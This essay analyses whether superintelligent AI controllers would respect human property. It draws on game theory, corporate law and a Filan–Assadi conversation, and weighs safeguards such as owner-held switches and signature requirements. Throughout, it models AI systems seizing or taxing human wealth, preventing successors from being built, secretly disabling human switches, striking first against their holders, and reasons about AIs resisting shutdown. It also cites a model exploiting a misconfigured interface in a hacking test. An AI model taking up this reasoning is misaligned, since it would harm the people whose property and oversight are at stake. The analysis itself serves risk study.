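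Expecting to lose power can also make a party behave worse. In *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, two parties alternate in office and are both tempted to overspend. More intense competition helps them agree on restraint if the government can't borrow, but can destroy the agreement if it can borrow. An AI that expected a stronger successor might also be able to act before it lost power. It could spend or hide its savings, or even stop anyone from building the successor. That last option would protect its savings whether or not it had robbed humans.

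Courts are another way for rivals to restrain each other. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argued that politicians tolerate judges who can overrule them because an independent court will also restrain their opponents, who may soon be in power. In his model, parties keep supporting an independent court only if politics is competitive enough, the court's rulings are moderate enough, and the parties are risk-averse and forward-looking. A preliminary empirical test supported the model.

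For AI systems, moderate rulings would correspond to a rule that requires the strong to give up little, as when G is 1. Risk aversion is harder to predict. Suppose an AI will have 100 units of wealth in retirement, or 120 if it robs people and saves the proceeds. Suppose also that it has no risk of being robbed unless it robs people first, and that any successor who robs it will take everything. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible will refrain if the theft creates at least a 17 percent risk of being robbed. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, so that each extra unit matters less, a 9 percent risk is enough.

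### A last generation

All of these chains depend on each generation expecting a stronger one to follow. If C knew that nothing stronger would ever replace it, it could rob everyone without risk. B would then expect to lose its savings however it behaved, so it would take what it could while it was strongest, and A would do the same for the same reason. Cooperation unravels in the same way when a company is known to stop needing outside money on a certain date.

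Uncertainty about which generation will be last weakens A's reason for restraint less than certainty would. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that A's successor will be the final generation and will rob A whatever A does. A's conduct matters only in the other half of cases, so to deter A, the theft would have to raise the risk in those cases by 42 percentage points instead of 21. If the chance of a final generation were above 79 percent, no increase in risk would be large enough to deter A. With G at 1, A could still have reason for restraint until the chance was almost 99 percent.

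Filan found it plausible that AI systems would keep improving after humans became obsolete. He thought there might eventually be nothing more to gain from each atom of matter, though he and Assadi agreed that this limit was far away. Assadi added that much economic progress comes from social innovations, such as better ways to manage large companies, and these might continue after basic science was finished.

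Assadi suggested that even random fashions could make an AI obsolete. When he was twelve, children wore Silly Bandz, which were animal-shaped rubber bracelets. The AI systems best at making them might not be best at making whatever became popular next.

But an AI that loses its job to a change of fashion hasn't necessarily lost the ability to defend itself. It could also come back into fashion, so such systems would resemble political parties that take turns in office. They would have good reason to protect each other's savings while out of work. This reasoning wouldn't cover humans, who would never get a turn. If progress did end, Assadi would have to rely on the strongest systems' fear of a strike by weaker ones.

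### Upgrades instead of retirement

An AI that could always improve itself would never have to retire. Suppose an AI, A, has 100 units of resources and could keep up with another AI, B, by using 15 of them on an upgrade. A would then lose at most 15 units from becoming weak, so it would not give up 20 to avoid that danger.

Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought it would be harder, because developers can design an AI from the start to accept upgrades, while brains didn't evolve for this. Assadi answered that a digital emulation of a human brain would have some of the same advantages. He said he wasn't convinced by Nick Bostrom's argument in *Deep Utopia* that people modified enough to stay useful would no longer be recognisably human. Assadi may be right, but people who could keep up with AI systems would hardly need the protection of a precedent, unlike those who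 can't or won't change that much.

Upgrading would help an AI avoid becoming obsolete more than copying itself would, since copies of an outdated model are also outdated. But upgrading might change what the AI wants. Assadi pointed out that neither brains nor AI systems store their values separately from everything else, so he expects values to drift as AI systems develop. An AI that wanted paperclips might rather retire and spend its savings on them than become a cleverer system that wanted something else. The fear of obsolescence would affect such an AI most.

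### A rule about the weak or a rule about humans

Suppose AI systems have taken human property, and one AI system, C, is now considering whether to take the property of another, A. C could describe the earlier event as the useful taking from the useless, which would make it a precedent for taking from A, or as AI systems taking from biological creatures, which would not.

Assadi expects AI systems to worry about the broader description. *The case for AI property rights* refers to Martin Niemöller's lines that begin "first they came for". Niemöller was a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He had relied on a boundary that the people in power could move, and he turned against the regime when it began to target Christians with recent Jewish ancestors, including members of his own congregation.

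Some limits on confiscation have held better. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, starting with the smaller ones. In 1547 his son's government took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. But the confiscations didn't spread to landowners in general. Many landowners bought monastic land and kept it even when Henry's Catholic daughter Mary became queen. They could easily see the difference between a monk and themselves. They also sat in Parliament and could defend their property. An obsolete AI could not do that, so its position would be closer to that of the chantries.

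Suppose A thinks that a successor following the broad rule would be 40 percentage points more likely to rob it, and that the narrow rule would make no difference. If G is 20, A refrains only if it thinks the successor is at least 53 percent likely to adopt the broad rule, but if G is 1, a likelihood of less than 3 percent is enough.

If a controller tried to keep the precedent narrow, perhaps with a law that only AI systems may own property, later systems would still decide what the law meant. Filan described AI systems that excluded humans for lacking some form of "super-communication" and might then have to worry about later systems with something better. Those later systems could count only systems with the new ability as AI systems. Assadi's argument works only if the strongest systems take this possibility seriously, and some probably would.

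### Whether successors need a precedent

A superintelligent successor would not have to watch A rob humans to learn that it could gain by robbing A, unlike the boy in the Grimm story, who learned how to treat old people by watching his parents. If the successor were strong enough to rob A alone, it would consider its own gain and what might later happen to it, and A's good behaviour would affect neither.

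Precedent could matter more if many successors shared power. None of them could safely rob A alone, since the others might take A's side, so each would have to guess what the rest would do. An earlier robbery that the strong had joined or tolerated would help them guess. If nobody had ever robbed the weak, the successors would have no obvious occasion to start. This applies Assadi's idea of property as a focal point to obsolete AI systems instead of humans.

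Even then, precedent matters only if A's behavior could substantially change what its successors do. If they are already 85 percent likely to rob A however it behaves, taking from humans can raise that chance by at most 15 percentage points, less than the 21 needed to deter A. A would take the 20 because it expected to lose its savings anyway. AI systems that are pessimistic about their successors are therefore more dangerous to humans, even if their pessimism is mistaken.

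Other AI systems might also set the precedent first. In the earlier example of 200 independent AI systems, there was about a 63 percent chance that at least one would start taking from humans. A's restraint then matters only in the remaining 37 percent of cases, so the required increase in risk rises from 21 points to about 57. Precedents commonly have this problem because the thief keeps what it takes, while everyone who will later be weak bears the risk.

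### Why people still eat pigs

Many people now expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans, and most of these people still eat meat. Filan raised this with Assadi as a counterexample. If expecting a stronger successor makes agents treat the weak well, these people should be sparing pigs in the hope that AI systems will spare humans.

Assadi returned to his point that animals kill too, which Filan thought was the wrong kind of reciprocity. In Assadi's own argument, AI systems respect human property because they fear stronger AI systems. Whether pigs kill each other should matter as little as whether humans rob each other. Assadi could fairly say that his case would be weaker if humans attacked AI systems, but most farmed pigs never attack anyone.

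Assadi's better reply was that AI systems, unlike most people so far, will expect to be surpassed. He added that perhaps the argument should make him go back to being vegetarian. But people who work on AI risk also take the prospect of being surpassed seriously. Filan was fairly sure that vegetarianism is more common among them than in the general population, but said that most of them are not vegetarian.

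This is better evidence than most analogies in the debate, because it concerns people who foresee a stronger successor and have power over a weaker species. The comparison is still imperfect, because one person's diet has almost no effect on how humanity treats animals, so someone could accept the argument and keep eating pork. If there were only a few AI controllers, each would have much more influence over the precedent. But some of these people may doubt that AI systems will care how humans treated pigs, and AI controllers could have the same doubt about their own successors.

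Assadi also argued that pigs are in an unusually bad position because people want their bodies in particular, and hardly anything else in the universe is as good to eat. An AI would have much less use for human bodies, since most of the matter that people control is outside them. This may reassure people who fear being killed, but it is worrying for them as owners, because their property would tempt an AI.

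### Unknown observers

A singleton would have no successor to fear on Earth. The precedent argument could restrain it only because the singleton couldn't be sure that nothing stronger existed elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more immensely powerful beings such as distant civilisations or the operators of a simulation we live in. They might share norms and treat a newcomer according to how they predicted it would behave.

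Bostrom doesn't claim that these norms would favour humans. He suggests that powerful civilisations might have more say in them, and he warns people against insisting on their own. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that his idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligent AI systems and aliens would want. Assadi told Filan that for any being that rewards a behaviour, one can imagine another that would punish it. Filan replied that evolution makes some kinds of being more likely than others.

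In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares argued that an AI able to cooperate with distant agents would do so only to further its own goals. For the AI to spare human property, he argued, some observer would have to care about humans in particular and offer the AI more than the property was worth to it.

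## What restraint would cost, and taking by lawful means

The less human property is worth to an AI controller, the less reason the controller needs to leave it alone. To be deterred from a theft worth 100, the controller with future trade worth 450 would have to stand to lose about 22 percent of that trade. For a theft worth 1, about 0.2 percent would be enough. This suggests that humans would be safest once they owned only a tiny part of a huge AI economy.

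### A small fraction of a large fortune

Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system has so much else in it. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, says this view is common among "e/accs", who want AI development to go faster. He considers AI systems that enclose the Sun in a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy they collect by about 4.5 ten-billionths, the fraction of the sky that Earth covers as seen from the Sun. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he could easily send to any stranger who asked, but doesn't.

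Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault would give someone $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Even if Arnault spent his money at random, it would run out after about 2.2 billion payments of $77, and he could spend $77 on far more than 2.2 billion things.

The same is true in the trade example. If no partner would leave over the theft, the controller loses 450 × 0 = 0, so it takes the property whether G is 100 or a millionth. A low G helps only if the controller has some reason, however weak, to hold back.

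That reason doesn't have to be self-interested. One reader replying to Yudkowsky's essay cited arguments by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that superintelligent systems might care a little about people. If so, a low G would matter a lot. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he takes this to mean that the solar system wouldn't need to be large if AI systems did care about people.

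Other readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, perhaps $100 million in total, but he presumably chose causes he cared about, so this doesn't weaken the analogy much. A better objection was that people would only be asking to keep what they already have. This matters because G is net of the cost of taking. A controller would have to make an exception for Earth to leave a gap in a solar shell, but it could leave a name in a share register by doing nothing. If a million small shareholders owned shares worth 1 in total, and removing them would cost 2 in paperwork and disputes, even a controller that cared nothing for them would let them stay. But automation would probably make the paperwork cheaper, and a controller could avoid most of it by taxing everyone at once.

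Yudkowsky also has to assume that some AI system would want the last sliver of sunlight. He argues that companies train AI systems on harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence, and that an AI content with a few gigawatts would not be the most profitable one to build. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which was given a test of hacking skills in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence that o1 persisted at an assigned task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources. Still, if there were many AI systems, only a few would have to want that much.

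### What the other systems would object to

Suppose partners who account for 30 percent of the controller's trade would leave if it openly seized human property worth 100. It would lose 135 by seizing the property, so it refrains. But suppose nobody would leave over a tax, and each year the controller can collect 3 percent of whatever property humans still have. With δ at 0.9, the tax is worth about 24 to the controller today, and it loses no trade.

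Assadi's argument about property as a focal point has the same gap. According to *The case for AI property rights*, the argument works only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to another focal point. They could tax human owners without switching, so the argument doesn't rule out taking property by lawful means.

Company law has a similar weakness, even in countries with good courts. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) describes a French company controlled by the Peronnet family. The family set up a second company, which it owned outright, to build a warehouse and lease it to the first. The rent repaid the loan for the building. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the first company could have built the warehouse itself. The court ruled for the family because the lease had a legitimate business purpose and the first company's sales had grown,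 but it didn't consider whether the rent was fair.

A superintelligent controller could presumably always find a plausible business purpose for an arrangement that takes from human owners by lawful means. Other AI systems might recognize the pretext more easily than a human judge would, but that would matter only if they also regarded the arrangement as a breach and cared about it.

### New capital that humans do not own

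Owners can lose most of their share of an economy through dilution, even if nobody issues cheap shares or takes anything from them. If human wealth grows 5 percent a year and total wealth grows 30 percent, people will be 63 percent richer after ten years, but total wealth will be almost fourteen times as large. The human share will have fallen to about 12 percent of its starting level, so people who began with 90 percent of everything would have less than 11 percent.

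Human wealth might grow more slowly because most of the growth could come from new kinds of capital, as Europe's landowners found. An index fund wouldn't fully solve this problem, because it buys companies that are already listed, and a fast-growing new firm may be able to finance itself from its profits without listing. AI investors would also often understand the new industries much better than human investors would.

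Small gaps between the growth of an owner's wealth and the growth of the economy add up quickly. Suppose a woman puts everything into a fund that misses some of the new firms, so it returns 25 percent a year while the economy grows 30 percent. After ten years, her share of total wealth will have fallen to about 68 percent of what it was. If the fund matches the economy exactly but she spends 2 percent of her wealth each year, her share will fall to about 82 percent. AI systems that worked faithfully for human owners could find better investments for them, which would slow the decline but wouldn't offset what people spent.

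This kind of dilution seems to be ordinary economic change. The woman still has everything she bought, and nobody has broken a promise to her, so the other AI systems have nothing to punish. An agreement among AI controllers never to sell humans a stake in anything new would be closer to a wrong, although a founder normally has no duty to accept outside shareholders.

Dilution would also make the remaining human property safer from open theft. If G grew with human wealth and the controller's trade grew with the whole economy, then after ten years partners who account for less than 3 percent of that trade would be enough to deter theft, compared with 22 percent at the start. This still assumes that some partners would leave in response to theft.

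### Taxes that apply to everyone

A tax can fall mainly on humans without mentioning them. A yearly levy of 3 percent on everyone's wealth would halve a human owner's principal in about 23 years if she lived on the returns. The wealth of an AI system that reinvested a 30 percent return would still grow by 26 percent a year after the levy.

A tax on land could work faster. Suppose a retired teacher lives on a plot that would earn 50 a year under solar panels, and the government taxes land at 80 percent of what it could earn. An AI system that put panels there could pay the tax of 40 and keep 10. The teacher's pension is 30 a year, so she has to sell. The law treats her and the AI system the same, and she may even get a fair price for the land, though the tax has lowered its value. But she still loses her home and may not be able to afford another.

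Other AI systems would find it hard to call such taxes theft, because human economists recommend similar ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a country whose residents own the AI systems that replace its workers. It lists taxes on wealth, capital gains and dividends among the "ordinary" remedies for the inequality that would follow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calculates that a capital tax funding a basic income could distribute after-tax income in the same way as sharing out the capital.

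Those proposals return the money to people. Most people own little, so they would gain from even a high wealth tax if the revenue were divided equally among humans. An AI-run government could copy the tax but spend the revenue on data centres. So the clearest sign of expropriation is probably where the money goes, and a trading partner that looked only at the wording of the tax law would miss it.

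Fear of precedent might give people some protection here. Obsolete AI systems living on their savings would also pay a wealth tax, so they and any system that expected to become obsolete would have reason to oppose it. They would have less reason to oppose a land tax, because an obsolete AI could keep its savings in shares and run on a few chips, while people need land to live on and grow food. A rule against taxes aimed at humans might not prevent a land tax either.

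### Buyouts at a low price

In a *freeze-out*, a controlling shareholder forces the minority to sell, often for less than their shares are worth. *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2010) studied freeze-outs in Bulgaria, where a mass privatisation in 1998 had put more than a thousand companies on the stock exchange. Of the 822 companies with usable records, 492 left the exchange before a new law took effect in 2002. In 386 of these, nobody had traded the shares for three months, so the controllers didn't have to make the minority an offer and delisted the company without one.

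The other 106 controllers had to offer at least the average market price of the previous three months, but they could push that price down first. Some issued cheap shares to themselves. Others appear to have arranged large trades with related parties at very low prices. In seven cases, these trades made up an average of 89 percent of trading volume, at prices 81 percent below those of other trades, which would have cut the minimum offer by about 72 percent. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the average offer was about a quarter of what the shares were really worth.

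The new law banned delisting without an offer and required both the regulator and a majority of the minority shareholders to approve the price. In the 21 offers that followed, the final price averaged 74 percent above the recent market price. Minority shareholders also began to take part equally when companies issued new shares. The law didn't apply to companies that had already left the exchange, and their controllers kept diluting minority shareholders, which suggests that the law caused the change.

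But reported profits then fell at the companies whose minority shareholders had been at greatest risk. Atanasov and colleagues think the controllers of these companies had started diverting more of the cash instead, though they can't rule out other explanations. The minority shareholders were still much better off overall. Black told Kellogg Insight (2012), in *"Equity Tunneling" Affects Market Outcomes*, that share prices at high-risk companies had roughly tripled. So closing one route can be worthwhile even if controllers then make more use of another.

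The Bulgarian regulator could work out a fair price because it could understand the companies. Pricing a business that only a superintelligent system understood would be much harder. Even in ordinary companies, shareholders often depend on the controller's figures. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues describe how Volkswagen bought a small stake in its subsidiary Audi for 145 marks a share, based on its own valuation. Two weeks later, it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a much larger stake. Germany's highest court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint because, it held, a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty.

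A forced sale at a price like those in Bulgaria wrongs the owner even where it is legal, because she loses most of the value of her claim and never agreed to the payment. It is probably also the riskiest of these methods for an AI controller's reputation. Other AI systems could work out what the shares were worth, and any that held minority stakes would have reason to worry about how the controller had treated the human shareholders.

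### Rising prices

People could keep all their property and still become unable to afford what they need. Suppose a man has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on land and energy. His income grows 5 percent a year, while the price of land and energy rises 30 percent a year, as fast as total wealth. After ten years his income is 163, but the same land and energy cost 276. If he had spent only 5 on them at the start, they would now cost 69, leaving him 94 for everything else, most of which might have become much cheaper.

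Energy might not become very expensive, because AI systems would build more power plants. It would be harder to add land on Earth, but someone who owned their house and solar panels wouldn't have to pay the higher prices. A land tax would still get them into trouble, because their bill would rise with the price of land.

In an extreme case, even an AI that cared a little about people might let them die. One reply to Yudkowsky describes a hypothetical AI that would pay a dollar for a person's survival, in an economy that is taking the Earth apart to build solar collectors. Breathable air and food would then be expensive manufactured goods, and a dollar wouldn't buy nearly enough of them.

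Rising prices are usually ordinary economic change, since outbidding a tenant for a flat doesn't rob her. A controller that withheld electricity to drive up the price would be doing something worse. But the distinction would matter little to someone who still owned all her original shares and couldn't afford food.

### Living on a shrinking share

If prices of necessities stay manageable, people could live very well on a tiny share of the economy. Suppose human wealth grew 5 percent a year for fifty years while total wealth grew 30 percent a year. People would be more than eleven times as rich as at the start, but their share of total wealth would be about 0.002 percent of what it had been. An annual levy of 3 percent on their wealth would slow its growth to just under 2 percent a year if they reinvested all their returns. A levy of more than about 4.8 percent would make them poorer even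 if they spent nothing.

People with little property would need another source of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that a basic income would have to rise in step with total capital income to keep its effect on inequality, and that capital owners would have reason to lobby for slower increases. If AI systems owned most of the capital, they would have the same reason to lobby and probably more influence.

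AI controllers could also openly take some of what humans own, but not all of it. Filan told Assadi on AXRP that countries often take only some of another country's property, and that this must sometimes be rational in a narrow sense. Assadi agreed, and considers Jefferson's policy towards Native American tribes an example.

Filan asked whether Assadi therefore expected a war that would wipe out about 10 percent of human property. Assadi thought this much more likely if people refused to let AI systems own anything. He said that people who accepted AI ownership would have no reason to fight. If people denied AI systems all rights, they might eventually lose a war and end up with less than they were supposed to get, "but we still get something". Filan pointed out that the AI systems might start the war. Assadi agreed and said he didn't rule out nationalist ideologies among AI systems.

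Assadi's case against theft is strongest when an AI takes everything humans own, which every other owner would notice and fear, and weaker when it takes a tenth and promises to stop. If human wealth was growing 5 percent a year, a single loss of 10 percent would set people back only about two years. But losing 10 percent every two years would slowly shrink their wealth.

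## Keeping AI dependent on humans by design

An AI controller that needed nothing from people could keep taking their property, a tenth at a time. Its need for human workers would probably end once robots could do their jobs. But people might be able to deliberately create a new kind of dependence by keeping control of something that AI systems would value highly.

### What makes a hostage credible

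A *hostage* is something one party values that the other can destroy or withhold if the first breaks a promise. Medieval rulers sometimes handed over their children as hostages. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary trade between companies.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, considers a supplier that must build special equipment before the buyer knows whether it will want the goods. Suppose the equipment costs 12 and has no other use, and making the goods costs another 20. The buyer is equally likely to value the goods at anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge 40 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever it values the goods at less than 40, although they cost only 20 to make. If the buyer instead puts up a hostage worth 12, which the supplier keeps after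 a cancellation, the supplier can charge 32 and still break even. The buyer then cancels only when it values the goods at less than 20, and it gains from giving the hostage because its expected profit rises from 18 to 20.

AI controllers might agree to arrangements that would make them lose a great deal if they robbed people, at least while they still needed human permission for something. People would be more willing to hand over power stations to a controller under such an arrangement.

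According to Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), a hostage binds only if the giver values it more than the gain from breaking the promise. If a controller could gain 100 by taking human property, it would have to value the hostage at more than 100, whatever the hostage was worth to humans.

A hostage works better when it is useless to whoever holds it. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, imagines someone who orders rice for delivery next month. A cash deposit would discourage the buyer from refusing the rice, but it would also tempt the seller to keep the money and sell the rice to somebody else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy. Williamson similarly advises a king who loves two daughters equally to hand over the ugly one. However, Parisi (2017) points out that the holder may find it hard to tell how much the giver values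 such a hostage.

According to Friedman, King Stephen of England gave the baron John Marshal three days to surrender a castle in the twelfth century and took John's son William as a hostage. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen had grown fond of William and didn't kill him. The hostage failed because John thought he could replace his son and because Stephen wasn't willing to carry out the threat. Machines could fail as hostages for either reason.

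### From basic income to owner-held switches

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control over capital each would give to ordinary people. Leaving aside philanthropy, which gives them none, there are four main types:

| Proposal | What people would control | How an AI controller could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Votes for politicians who tax and regulate companies | Stop the payments |
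| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, plus a state that votes as a shareholder | Change the fund's rules or managers |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and dividends, without the state in between | Cancel or dilute the shares |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Equipment that each owner can direct, shut down or destroy | Disable the switches or stop people from using them |

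Shares could also carry extra powers, such as a veto for small shareholders over some changes to company policy. But a vote or veto is useful only if the company's managers obey it, while a switch could work even if every manager, court and official ignored the switch's owner.

Trammell and Ho are mostly concerned with wealthy humans and the state, but their comparison with strikes applies to AI controllers too. Just as workers can withhold their labour, people with switches could withhold machines once robots did all the work. Trammell and Ho present the switches as an extreme illustration of what control over capital could mean. They say the idea might sound "cartoonish" and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would carry "immense risks" if done wrong.

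### How large the threat would have to be

Switches would deter a controller from taking human property if

share of capital covered × total value of capital × chance the switches work × chance people use them > G.

Suppose all capital is worth 1,000 to the controller, half of it has switches, the switches work 80 percent of the time, and there is a 50 percent chance that people would use them. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 200. If G is 100, the left-hand side is larger, so the controller leaves human property alone. If the chance that people would use the switches were only 20 percent, the left-hand side would be 80, and the controller would take the property.

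Switches that covered only the threatened property would deter very little. In the cement example, the savers' stake was worth 110 to whoever held it and cost 10 to take. If the switches covered only that stake, a thief would risk only the 10 it spent on trying. To deter the theft, people would have to use the switches, and the switches would have to work, more than 91 percent of the time. To make deterrence more likely, the switches would also have to cover capital that the controller already owned or earned money by running.

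The share of capital with switches could shrink quickly. If total capital grows 30 percent a year and none of the new capital has switches, the share halves about every 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3). A share that starts at 50 percent would fall to less than 4 percent after ten years.

The fall in share is less serious than it sounds because total capital is growing. Half of 1,000 is 500, and 3.6 percent of the total ten years later is still about 500. If the old machines lasted and kept their value, the left-hand side would stay at 200, and deterrence would fail only when G exceeded 200. This would take about 2.6 years if human property grew as fast as the economy, but 14 years if it grew 5 percent a year. With 5 percent growth, it would take about four and a half years if a tenth of the covered machines wore out each year and ordinary ones replaced them.

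A law could therefore preserve the deterrent without covering every new machine. If G grows by 5 percent and 10 percent of all machines wear out each year, about 19 percent of new equipment would need switches in the first year, and less than 3 percent by the tenth year.

### Building around the switches

These figures assume that the covered machines stay important to the controller. At first, they might be worth more than 500, because losing half the power stations would also stop many of the factories. Ten years later, the economy would be adding 500 of new capital about every six weeks. By then, the controller could have moved its essential work to machines without switches. If people destroyed the old machines, it might lose no more than their scrap value.

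People might not notice this happening. A superintelligent controller could keep the old power stations running and make them look essential, so that the owners overestimated the value of their hostage, as Stephen did. It would also have years to study the switches and look for ways to disable them.

### Whether people would use them

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied threats by someone who can't commit in advance to carrying them out. They found that such a threat can't extract money if carrying it out would be costly to the person making it, because the victim can refuse to pay.

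Suppose a woman receives 100 a year from equipment in a data centre, and an AI controller starts taxing her 3 a year. She has a switch that would destroy the equipment, but using it would lose her the remaining 97 a year, so the controller has little reason to believe she would do it. If the controller took all her equipment, she would have nothing left to lose, and her threat would be more believable. Switches that destroy capital therefore protect people better against seizure than against a small tax.

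A threat of temporary shutdown is more credible. Switching the equipment off for a month would cost the woman about 8, while ending the levy from next year on would be worth 57 to her at a discount factor δ of 0.95. The shutdown is therefore worthwhile for her if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of ending the levy. But if a million people own similar equipment in the data centre, her switch stops only a millionth of it, and every owner would prefer that the others switch theirs off instead.

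A public fund could make the decision for everyone. Trammell and Ho suggest that a sovereign wealth fund could be an easy way for citizens to coordinate their votes as shareholders, and that the state might install switches faster and more cheaply than millions of small owners could. The fund could also call a strike. But then a controller would only need to persuade, bribe or replace the people who ran the fund.

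The switches could also be automatic, stopping the machines whenever human owners disappear from the share register. Friedman suggests that Stephen might have done better in the war if he had been the sort of person who carries out a threat even when doing so no longer serves a purpose. An automatic switch would always carry out the threat, but it would also stop the machines if a corrupted database wrongly showed that the owners were gone.

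### Accidents and theft

Accidents limit how valuable a hostage can be. Raub shows that when someone can lose a hostage without breaking a promise, they will post it only if its value is below a certain limit. Suppose accidents destroy, on average, 1 percent of the 500 in covered capital each year, and the owners replace it. With δ at 0.95, replacing it costs 95 in today's terms, almost as much as the controller could gain from the theft. Switches that could only pause the machines would make accidents much less costly but would also be a weaker threat.

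Criminals, a hostile government or a rival AI might also gain control of the switches. A rival that would profit from destroying the controller's factories could threaten to do so more believably than owners who would lose their income if the factories were destroyed.

The switches would be a more tempting target if whoever held them could direct the machines as well as stop them, as in Trammell and Ho's version. They would then resemble the cash deposit in Friedman's example. Their rightful holders would also be tempted to misuse them. Williamson warns that the holder of a valuable hostage may contrive a breach of the agreement to keep it. If a government could take over an AI system's factories after any violation, it would have a strong incentive to find violations.

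### The cost of falling behind

Companies might avoid switches because they cost money. If switches lowered a company's growth from 30 percent a year to 27 percent, a rival without them would be 26 percent larger after ten years and about 60 percent larger after twenty. Countries that required switches would fall behind countries that didn't in the same way.

Individual owners might not want to pay for switches either. Trammell and Ho mention the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership also protects gun owners' neighbours. Switches could have a similar benefit, since they might deter a controller from taking anyone's property. But an owner would bear the whole cost of a switch and receive only a small part of the benefit, so people would probably buy too few. This is a good argument for a legal requirement, but a national law wouldn't stop capital from growing faster abroad.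 An agreement between countries might, if they could inspect each other's factories.

### Bonds, signatures and chokepoints

A controller could post a bond, which it would lose if it robbed people. Thompson includes bonds among the penalties that governments might impose on an AI system, but doesn't say who would hold them. If the controller had a 40 percent chance of losing the bond after a theft, the bond would have to be worth more than 250 to deter it from taking 100.

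The bond might be no safer than the property it protected. If people held it as money in an account that AI systems ran, the controller could take it back when it took everything else. Giving the bond to a rival AI would make it harder to recover, but the rival would profit from any accusation against the controller. A bond that people could destroy but not spend would be better, but it would bring back most of the problems with switches.

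Thompson also argues that a superintelligent AI might choose to limit its own power, for example by promising to keep to a fixed tax schedule or to take no more than a set share of what people produce. If people believed the promise, they might produce enough extra to make it worthwhile for the AI. But this gives an AI no reason to make such a promise to people who own things but produce nothing.

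A milder safeguard would require a human signature before certain transactions take effect. For instance, cancelling a person's shares would require her consent, and a new tax on land would need the approval of a human assembly. Bulgaria's rule that minority shareholders must approve a buyout worked similarly. A signature requirement destroys nothing if somebody makes a mistake, and refusing to sign does much less harm than wrecking a power station.

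A rule requiring human signatures could fail if the AI systems that ran the share register accepted a cancellation without one. The rule would then work only if other AI systems refused to recognise the transfer. It could still help those systems by making the breach obvious, whereas they might argue for years about whether a price was fair. A controller might also persuade people to sign, given how persuasive AI systems already are. People could properly check only a small number of decisions. Checking 10,000 transactions a day at five minutes each would take about 104 people working eight hours.

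People could also keep sole control of something that every AI system needed, as ASML does today with its chip-printing machines. Such a *chokepoint* has two advantages over switches. A growing economy would need more of the product every year, and people could threaten to stop selling it without destroying anything they owned.

A chokepoint can deter a controller from taking property only if doing without the chokepoint would cost the controller more than the property is worth. Suppose a substitute would cost 30 to develop and the controller would lose another 80 while it waited. The total of 110 would protect property worth 100. But if the controller developed the substitute before it took anything, it would pay only the 30. To prevent this, people would have to notice the project and stop it, which would be difficult if AI systems did most of the research. The people who ran the chokepoint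 might also use it to get a better deal for themselves while the controller robbed everyone else.

### A reason to strike first

All these devices could make AI systems more dangerous by posing a threat to them. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a side that expects an attack does best by attacking. A controller might therefore act before anyone could use the switches, by disabling them or incapacitating the people who hold them.

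Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if its target believes both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance won't. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him, and North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

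Suppose the controller would lose 400 on average if people used the switches. If it tried to disable them in secret, it would have a 70 percent chance of succeeding, and could then safely take 100 from people. If it failed, people would use the switches. The attempt has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so the controller won't try it if it is sure that people would never use the switches without cause.

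Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that people will use the switches anyway, by accident or because they have come to distrust the controller. With δ at 0.95, the controller's expected loss is about 64 if it accepts that risk and 50 if it tries to disable the switches, so it tries to disable them. It would do so at any risk above about 0.75 percent a year.

Covering more capital could help here. If the controller stood to lose 600 instead of 400, it would again do better to wait. But if the chance of unprovoked use were above about 2.3 percent a year, no amount of covered capital would deter the controller, because covering more would add more to its losses from waiting than to its losses from a failed attempt.

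People's reluctance to destroy their own income reassures a controller that behaves well, but it also reassures one that is planning a theft. Automatic switches would make punishment more certain, but they would also expose an honest controller to false alarms.

The danger might grow as the switches became less effective. If people saw that controllers would soon be able to disable the switches, they would have a reason to use them while they still could, perhaps to demand better terms. Controllers could foresee this and act earlier.

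One reply is that AI systems have a reason to strike first even without the switches, because the companies that own them can already shut them down. A shutdown could also end a system's existence, while a switch on a factory would threaten only the system's income. The objection is more serious for a later period, when people could no longer shut AI systems down and the switches might be the main threat people posed to them.

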